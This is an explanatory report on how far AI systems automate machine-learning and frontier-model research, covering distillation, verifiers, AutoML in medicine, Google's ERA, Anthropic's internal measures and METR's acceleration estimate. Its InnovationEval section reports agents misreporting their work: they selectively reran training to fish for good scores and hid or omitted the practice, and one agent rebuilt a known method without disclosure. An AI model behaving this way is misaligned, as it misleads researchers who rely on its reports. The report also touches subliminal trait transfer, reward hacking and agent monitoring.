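The channel between unrelated models therefore exists but is weak, at least for lists of numbers. A company that starts each new model from fresh weights should get some protection, while one that makes several versions from the same base model gets little. Ordinary prose may be a better carrier, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered text. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the method in one of those studies selects existing examples by scoring how well they agree with a biased teacher, so the teacher does not write the data itself.

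*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that the known ways of preventing subliminal learning require a developer to know which trait to look for. One method adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples, which is impossible if nobody has noticed the trait. On-policy distillation may increase the risk, because Tang and colleagues found that it passed on preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training.

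### How a student can overtake its teacher

Training a student model only to imitate its teacher doesn't push it to become better than the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the two match. An outside check adds information that the teacher didn't have. Suppose the teacher writes a correct program in 1% of its attempts. A unit test, which runs each program and compares the result with the expected one, can pick out the correct programs for use as training data. If the test never makes mistakes, all of that data is correct. A student trained on enough of it may solve a problem on its first attempt that took the teacher about a hundred attempts.

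This depends on how often the check passes bad work. If a share p of attempts is correct, and the check passes all of these along with a share f of the wrong ones, the share of correct examples in the training data is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Attempts that are correct | f = 0 | f = 0.1% | f = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 100% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 9% | 0.2% |

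A check with a 5% error rate is good enough for problems the model often solves. But on the hardest problems, where a student model has the most room to outperform its teacher, nearly all the answers that pass are wrong.

Formal mathematics comes closest to the f = 0 column. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, though it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove. Checks are a little weaker in programming, because a unit test covers only some inputs, which leaves room for reward hacking. A person or another model usually has to judge an essay or a piece of advice, and Yi and colleagues note that many kinds of training have no reliable reward.

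A mediocre checker can still help for a while. In Yi and colleagues' theory, repeated retraining on filtered output pulls a model towards the checker's estimate of the truth. If the checker is 0.1 units from the truth and the model starts 0.5 units away, retraining improves the model until it is about 0.1 away. A model that starts 0.05 away gets worse. Further improvement requires a better checker, which more rounds of retraining don't provide.

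Even a perfect check covers only what it measures. Voters in RSI Arena came to like one model more while it became less safe. A unit test will pass a correct program even if the program's style carries an unwanted trait from the teacher model.

Some checks, such as full-scale training runs, are also too expensive to repeat often. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems" (quoted in Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). Yang noted, as an example, that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line.

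## Does automated model building bring machine learning to new fields?

Many tasks have no model because hiring an expert to build one would cost more than the model is worth. By the earlier break-even calculation, cutting that cost to a fifteenth, which doesn't require general intelligence, could make about 15 times as many tasks worth building a model for. Some of those tasks should be in fields that have hardly used machine learning.

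The argument fails if most of these tasks lack data rather than affordable experts. It is much weaker if the cheap models don't work outside their builders' tests, or if people solve the same problems with a general chatbot instead. Companies and hospitals have been trying automated model building since 2018, so there is a fair amount of evidence, much of it from medicine.

### What Google promised

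In January 2018, Google began selling architecture search as a service. According to *Cloud AutoML*, Google's announcement of the service, only a handful of businesses had the talent and budget to make full use of machine learning. Customers could upload labelled pictures through a drag-and-drop page and get back a rough image classifier in minutes, or one ready for use in as little as a day. The service combined architecture search with transfer learning, which takes a network already trained on a large general collection and adjusts it to the customer's pictures, so customers needed fewer pictures than they would to train a network from scratch.

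Among the service's first users, the Zoological Society of London best fit the argument that automated model building brings machine learning to new fields. Its camera traps had taken millions of photographs of animals, and people were sorting them by species by hand. Disney was labelling the products in its online shop by character and colour, and the retailer Urban Outfitters wanted to label patterns and necklines. However, Urban Outfitters was still evaluating the service, and the Zoological Society described what it aimed to do with it. The society also had its own technology unit, which was working closely with Google's engineers, and most charities have neither a unit like that nor such help.

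Google Cloud closed its original AutoML products for images, tables, text and video in July and August 2024, and told customers to move to the same functions on a newer platform, Vertex AI. It ended the Vertex AI version for text in June 2025 and for video in July 2025, and directed those customers to Gemini, its general-purpose model. The image version was still running in August 2026.

### Doctors who train their own classifiers

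Doctors are good subjects for testing whether automated model building can bring machine learning to new fields, because they have labelled images and understand the labels, but few can program. Faes, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals*, used Google's service to train classifiers on five public collections of eye, skin and chest images. Two physicians did the work after ten hours of self-study, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*.

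A classifier's precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases it flags. The area under the precision–recall curve combines the two, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The physicians' classifiers scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on yes-or-no questions, and Faes and colleagues judged this comparable to leading expert-built systems. When they tested one of the skin classifiers on images from a separate collection in Edinburgh, it scored 0.47, with 52% precision and 49% recall.

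In *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026) used Vertex AI to train a classifier to detect glaucoma that needs a specialist. Training on 7,632 photographs took less than two hours, and precision and recall on 954 others were both 92.5%. The classifier correctly classified 91% of the glaucoma images and 94% of the rest.

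Those figures probably overstate the classifier's performance. Bachir and colleagues split the photographs by image rather than by patient, so pictures of the same person could be in both the training and test sets. Half of the photographs also showed glaucoma, a far higher share than a screening clinic would see. If 20 of every 1,000 people screened needed a specialist, the classifier would flag 18 of them and 59 of the other 980, so fewer than one in four of the people it flagged would need one.

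In *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*, Shenoy, Samra and colleagues in Leicester (2026) compared three code-free platforms on eye images from 289 patients. Papilledema is a swelling of the optic nerve that can be a sign of a brain tumour. The team kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it (guessing gives 0.5). Amazon's platform reached 0.90, Google's 0.88 and Medic Mind 0.82. Models built by specialist engineers have reached between 0.89 and 0.99, though on a different kind of eye image.

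Neither the Leicester study nor the glaucoma study tested its classifiers on data from elsewhere, which is typical. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a 2026 review of work on predicting diabetes, found that only a few studies had used such data, and that scores sometimes fell when they did. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* warns that its classifier may have learned differences in cropping or image quality between the two sets of X-rays, rather than what a fracture looks like.

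Expert-built classifiers also have trouble with new data, so automation isn't the only cause. But automation does remove the person most likely to ask whether the test was fair. These studies are good evidence that people without training can now build a classifier, and much weaker evidence that a hospital can use it.

### Predictions from tables

Hospitals and businesses record much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient or customer. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) presents a version of TabPFN, which lets users make predictions from tables without building a model of their own. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes and some new cases, and it predicts the new cases' outcomes in one pass without any change to its weights.

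The first version of TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by the model's developer, Prior Labs, describes a version that handles up to a million. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 finished 130 rating points ahead of AutoGluon, an AutoML system that tunes and combines many models, and took a fifth of the time. Under the rating formula used in RSI Arena, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons.

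Real use is often harder than that, because a model may have to make predictions for a hospital it has no data from, or for next year. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases, but carefully tuned conventional networks did better on new groups, later dates and very large tables. Prior Labs reports that on tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 and the tuned networks tied on new groups and later dates.

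An independent evaluation of an earlier version was less favorable. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve conventional models on twelve medical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. TabPFN beat the best conventional model on two tasks and lost on ten, and its typical running time was 5.5 times as long. Most of the differences in AUC were smaller than 0.02.

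The comparison put TabPFN at a disadvantage, because on each task it was measured against the highest scorer of the twelve. At least one of the tables also had more rows than version 2.5 was designed for. These results give a hospital with a good statistician little reason to switch. For a hospital without one, a model that scores within 0.02 of the best of twelve roughly supports the argument for wider use, provided the hospital can prepare the table.

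Some clinical teams have started to use TabPFN. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a tool that uses it to predict early whether breathing support without a tube will work for a patient whose lungs are failing. The tool's developers chose TabPFN because critical care studies usually produce small or medium-sized datasets.

### Google's system for writing scientific software

Scientists often need software that no existing product provides. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) that writes such programs. A scientist supplies a problem, data and a way to score the results, and a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise the score. Unlike AutoML, which chooses among models and settings, ERA can change any part of the program, including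 how it prepares the data.

ERA keeps every program it has written, and works next on the one with the highest value of

rᵢ + (1/n) × √N / (1 + vᵢ)

where n is the number of programs so far, rᵢ is the rank of program i (scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best), vᵢ counts the program and all its descendants, and N is the sum of those counts. Suppose there are ten programs and N is 36. The best program already has four descendants, so its value is 1 + 0.1 × 6/6 = 1.10. The second-best has none, so its value is 0.89 + 0.1 × 6/2 = 1.19, and ERA works on that one instead. The rule sends the search back to promising programs that it has neglected, which autoresearch's keep-or-discard rule cannot do.

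Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on a problem in biology. Laboratories that measure gene activity cell by cell get slightly different readings for technical reasons, and biologists need software that removes those differences without erasing biological ones. ERA developed 87 methods on one dataset, and the researchers tested them on six others. Forty of them beat every published method on a public leaderboard, and the best scored 14% higher than the best published one.

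| Source of the idea | Methods | Beat the leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published methods (ten) and one run with no advice | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of those 11 combined | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, a literature-search agent | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, an agent that proposes hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

Most of the winners combined previously published ideas. Before ERA, the field already had nearly 300 tools for this job. ERA produced a better model for a field that had many, which is useful but isn't what the argument for wider application predicts.

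ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions raise a similar doubt, since dozens of expert teams were already forecasting admissions. For the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the combined forecast coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Aygün and colleagues made this comparison after the season, when the actual admissions were known. The live results are more convincing. Google has submitted weekly forecasts since November 2025, and Google Research (2026) reports that they have been at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. The professor who runs those leaderboards also advises the project, but the forecasts were submitted before anyone could have known the outcomes.

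The clearest example of automated model building producing a model where none existed is one that maps carbon dioxide. NASA's OCO-2 satellite measures the gas precisely, but only along narrow tracks, and returns to each place every 16 days. The weather satellite GOES-East scans half the planet every ten minutes, but it was not designed to measure carbon dioxide. Google's researchers used ERA to build a small neural network that learned from OCO-2's readings to estimate the gas from GOES-East's data. Google Research reports that the estimates captured real variation when checked against OCO-2 data from other years and measurements from ground stations.

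ERA has also been used in economics. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report that an ERA-built model of US retail sales did at least as well as a commercial consensus estimate and a Chicago Federal Reserve forecast.

Google's scientists and their academic partners did all this work. Google only began to open a tool built with ERA to outside testers in May 2026. So far, ERA is evidence that experts can produce more models, in more areas, than before. ERA also depends on a score that a machine can compute, and many fields don't have one.

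### Whether the model was ever the hard part

Critics of AutoML objected soon after the 2018 launch that choosing an architecture is rarely the hard part of a project. Somebody still has to work out which question to ask, find out what data the organisation has, and clean it, then fit the model into a working system and notice when the incoming data change. Even *How AutoML is helping to bridge the AI skills gap*, a favourable Information Age article by a software vendor's employee, concedes that AutoML assumes a company already has "a large, reliable dataset".

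If the critics are right, the economic argument is much weaker. Suppose designing and training the model makes up a fifth of a project's cost. Automating that part completely cuts the total by 20%. Under the rule behind the earlier estimate, 1.25 times as many tasks then become worthwhile, not 15 times. If agents could also halve the cost of everything else, the figure would be 2.5. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but any realistic share for the other work would limit the gain in a similar way.

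*Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* (Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues, 2026) supports the critics, although it was meant to show how well automation works. The researchers used records from 2,604 elderly hip fracture patients at one Israeli hospital to predict who would die within a year of surgery. They built ten models by hand, then had OpenAI's o3 write a program for the same task and ran it unchanged.

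| Model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| XGBoost, the best of the hand-built models | 0.846 |
| Program written by o3 | 0.844 |
| Logistic regression, a long-established statistical method | 0.838 |
| TabTransformer, a neural network | 0.580 |

The o3 program did as well as the experts, but logistic regression was almost as good, so an expert had little to add once the data were ready. A bad choice of model was still possible, as the neural network shows. The hospital's record system had already organized the data, and people who knew the medicine had checked what each variable meant. The researchers also wrote the request to o3 so that it would follow the analysis they had already done. Similarly, *Automated Machine Learning Frameworks for Radiomics*, a 2026 comparison on ten sets of medical scans, found no statistically significant differences between the tools.

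This objection applies less to agents than it did to AutoML. In PostTrainBench, agents found their own training data on the web and filtered it, and ERA can read papers and rewrite the data preparation. But most tests in medicine have not included this kind of work. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Predictive Modeling in Biomedical Research* had eight language models write programs for four prediction tasks about pregnancy, such as predicting premature birth. In Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*, Sirota, one of the researchers, said that the data started "in good shape" and that generative AI could speed up the cleaning as well. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

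Other parts of the work are harder to hand over to an agent. An agent can sort photographs from camera traps, but it can't put the cameras in a forest, and it can't learn from diagnoses that nobody wrote down. Somebody also has to tell it whether a hospital would rather miss a case or send a healthy patient for a scan. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* notes that a clinical model depends on numerous decisions, including how people generated and compiled the data. An agent could carry out many of those decisions, but someone who knows the clinic would have to say which ones were sensible.

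### General-purpose models as the rival explanation

Machine learning may have spread mainly because general-purpose models became good enough that most people didn't need a model of their own. In 2018, a shop that wanted to sort customers' emails by subject had to label examples and train a classifier, but now it can describe the subjects to a chatbot in a sentence or two. When Google launched Cloud AutoML, it said more than 10,000 businesses were already using its cloud AI services, which included ready-made models for speech, translation and vision.

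The most direct evidence is what happened to AutoML Text. Google Cloud tells former users that recent language models such as Gemini understand a range of language tasks better than the AutoML text model did, and that customers can adapt Gemini just by writing a prompt. It also notes that Gemini doesn't provide the confidence scores that AutoML Text gave with its answers, so a business that used those scores to pass doubtful cases to a person needed another way to identify them. Google has its own reasons to prefer running one model to running several products, and its notices don't say how many customers moved to Gemini or gave up. Still, the rival explanation is probably right for text.

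This argument is much less convincing for the carbon dioxide map or the hospital forecasts. Those needed models fitted to particular measurements, and Google built them even though it has Gemini. Its image service also lasted longer than its text service. So custom models seem to matter most where the data are unlike the text and pictures on the web, which includes much of science and medicine but perhaps not much ordinary office work.

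General-purpose models now do the building. Gemini writes ERA's programs, and o3 wrote the one for hip fractures. The code-free platforms in Leicester involved no language model, but they still started from networks already trained on large collections of everyday images.

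## How much of the work of building frontier models do AI systems already do?

Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and outsiders can't observe the work, so most of the evidence about AI's share of it comes from those companies. Anthropic has published detailed figures and has let an independent evaluator study its internal data. Other researchers have tested AI agents doing AI research without help, and the results were much less impressive.

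### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. If anything, 80% is an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

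Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, but Anthropic would probably have assigned someone to it already if it had been worth four years of an engineer's pay.

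METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked out in July what the extra code might mean for research. Under a standard economic formula, if researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code and now produce M times as much of it, their research output rises by a factor of

M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

when coding was half the job. This assumes that each new line is as useful as an old one, and that plentiful code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose instead that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even free code could then only double the output, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. The research would need only twice as much code, so three-quarters of the code that engineers now produce would be surplus.

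In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it.

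Estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be right, because someone who already did the most valuable tasks first will gain less from the extra tasks they now have time for.

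### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

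These numbers depend on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Engineers have already optimized the code for real training runs, so there is less to gain. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But since every Claude model started from the same code, the rise from threefold to 52-fold is good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of task.

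Anthropic also gave agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

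The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also worked for perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers kept ordinary hours. Being able to work longer is an advantage of machine labour, but the difference in hours makes the comparison a poor measure of who had the better ideas.

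### Choosing the next step

Research also requires deciding what to do next. To test how well Claude models do this, Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

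Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. It ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results together show how far the models still have to go. Let q be the share of all moments at which researchers make a poor choice, and suppose that Claude wins 64% of comparisons at those moments and 20% at the rest. Over all moments it would then win a share of

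0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

which exceeds one-half only if q is above 68%. Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong two-thirds of the time, so following Claude's advice at every step would make their work worse. They could still benefit by asking for it when they are unsure. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months also suggests that judgement of this kind is improving, although a Claude model did the judging.

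### The share of work that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic began publishing a broader measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for outsiders to follow how far AI systems are building their own next versions. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

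Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the grades. If Claude tends to exaggerate its own role, the error will affect every grade. The scale also has few steps, so a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads". The jump from 1% to 26% is therefore a poor guide to how fast Claude's abilities grew.

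Much of the supervision is automatic too. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority.

OpenAI aims to build an automated "research intern" and, by March 2028, a true automated AI researcher. In July, it advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this contribution doesn't appear in OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks. A good intern might save researchers roughly as much time, but the claim reveals little about how much help the model needed.

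### An outside estimate of the pace

None of these figures establishes that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether they are. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free use of its models.

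The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic's models improve about as much in one year as they did in two before.

| Comparison | New rate divided by earlier rate |
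| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It suggested that the result across all developers may have been lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

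The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the increase is simply divided in that proportion, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less certain about the 80%, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

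AI must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two to have this effect, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple growth model to estimate very roughly that the speed-up would have to be tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff informally report, but well above the 2.83-fold gain that METR derived from the amount of code. Better models since the spring and help with tasks other than coding could explain some of the difference. If not, AI may have contributed less to the progress than METR estimated.

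Outsiders can't settle this question, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

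Bot Mutiny reports two further disclosures. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they can't check METR's judgement about AI's share of the work or its reasons. They therefore have to take this stronger conclusion largely on trust, although METR has little obvious reason to exaggerate.

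Benchmarks also capture less of a model's improvement as it approaches the top score, which could hide some of the acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in METR's tests of public models, whose abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Even with access to internal data, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life".

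### Agents alone with a research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI agents do research unaided, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then had researchers who wrote the paper review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online because nobody had published it, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

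The experiment used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ too much from the data given to a tabular model such as TabPFN. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional GPU credit and full web access. The reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers.

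| Score | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair only one fault, which was in the agent software. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses were also similar to the researchers' own.

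But the agents abandoned the promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from the model's internal workings, and when those failed, it concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

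The agents also had evidence that their papers were bad. Each could use a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and in 15 rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a person might have started again with better data. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better research agents, but two bad papers can't show whether this reviewer would recognise a good one.

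Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. These are reasons to doubt the exact scores but not the rejections, which the agents' own reviewer agreed with. Some of the collaborators thought better agent software would help, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, Codex. The repeat failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models might still do better, and the team plans to test some of them on more papers.

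### Rediscovering a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a narrower test with a numerical score. Agents try to invent a new post-training method, and the test compares the gain with that of a recent human invention (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

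Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared the methods after similar running times, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best scores. If a method has no effect and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the extra runs only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

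Kirgis and colleagues found no such behaviour in their agents, which dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. The tasks may explain the difference. InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise, while those in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy reviewers who would look for weak evidence. Two small experiments can't establish the cause, but they suggest that an agent's honesty in one kind of research doesn't reliably predict its honesty in another.

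Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented the method. They still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Even an agent that was given the paper's text fell short, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. The shadow evaluations showed that agents can get experiments to run, but getting the full benefit of a new method also requires working out why a first version performs badly.

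### Why a company can speed up while agents fail alone

Agents can save a company a lot of time on a research project even if they can't complete it alone. Suppose a project takes a team ten weeks, two to choose questions and judge results and eight to write code and run experiments. If agents cut the eight weeks to two, the team finishes in four weeks, or 2.5 times as fast. If somebody then needs an extra week to check for the kind of misleading results that Epoch found, the project takes five weeks, which is still twice as fast.

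The measurements also cover different things. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where software can score the results and agents can make many attempts. The index could rise quickly while the ability to do open-ended research rose slowly, and METR is uncertain how these scores relate to broader ability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects. The best models averaged 65% by the standards Epoch applies to its staff, which is lower than their results on many benchmarks would suggest.

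It is harder to say how much frontier development depends on the work that agents do badly. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could automate most of its progress with agents that never have a great idea. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at frontier AI companies requires open-ended research.

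InnovationEval is some evidence against the most optimistic version of Anthropic's argument. SDPO improved one stage of training, a much smaller advance than a new architecture, yet the agents couldn't match it even when given the paper. But a company can run many 3,000-GPU-hour attempts, and its engineers can step in when an agent gives up. Anthropic's faster progress more plausibly comes from many engineers working with agents than from agents making discoveries by themselves.

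### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing or other inputs.

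In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

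In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Neither condition requires an AI system to complete a project alone, so Anthropic could meet both while people still chose the research questions and decided which results to believe.

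## Does a system that rewrites itself become better at rewriting itself?

Some researchers have built systems that need less supervision than the agents at Anthropic. An agent edits its own code, software tests the edited version, and the better versions make the next edits. If each version is also better at editing than the last, the gains could build on one another. These systems produce agents with higher test scores, but very few experiments have checked whether those agents are also better at editing their own code.

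### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

In 1981, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb. It could also write new rules, change old ones and score their usefulness, and it could apply this process to its own machinery. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (赵志民, 2026) recounts how EURISKO won that year's national tournament of Traveller, a game of space combat. The program designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted its designs after defeats. It won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

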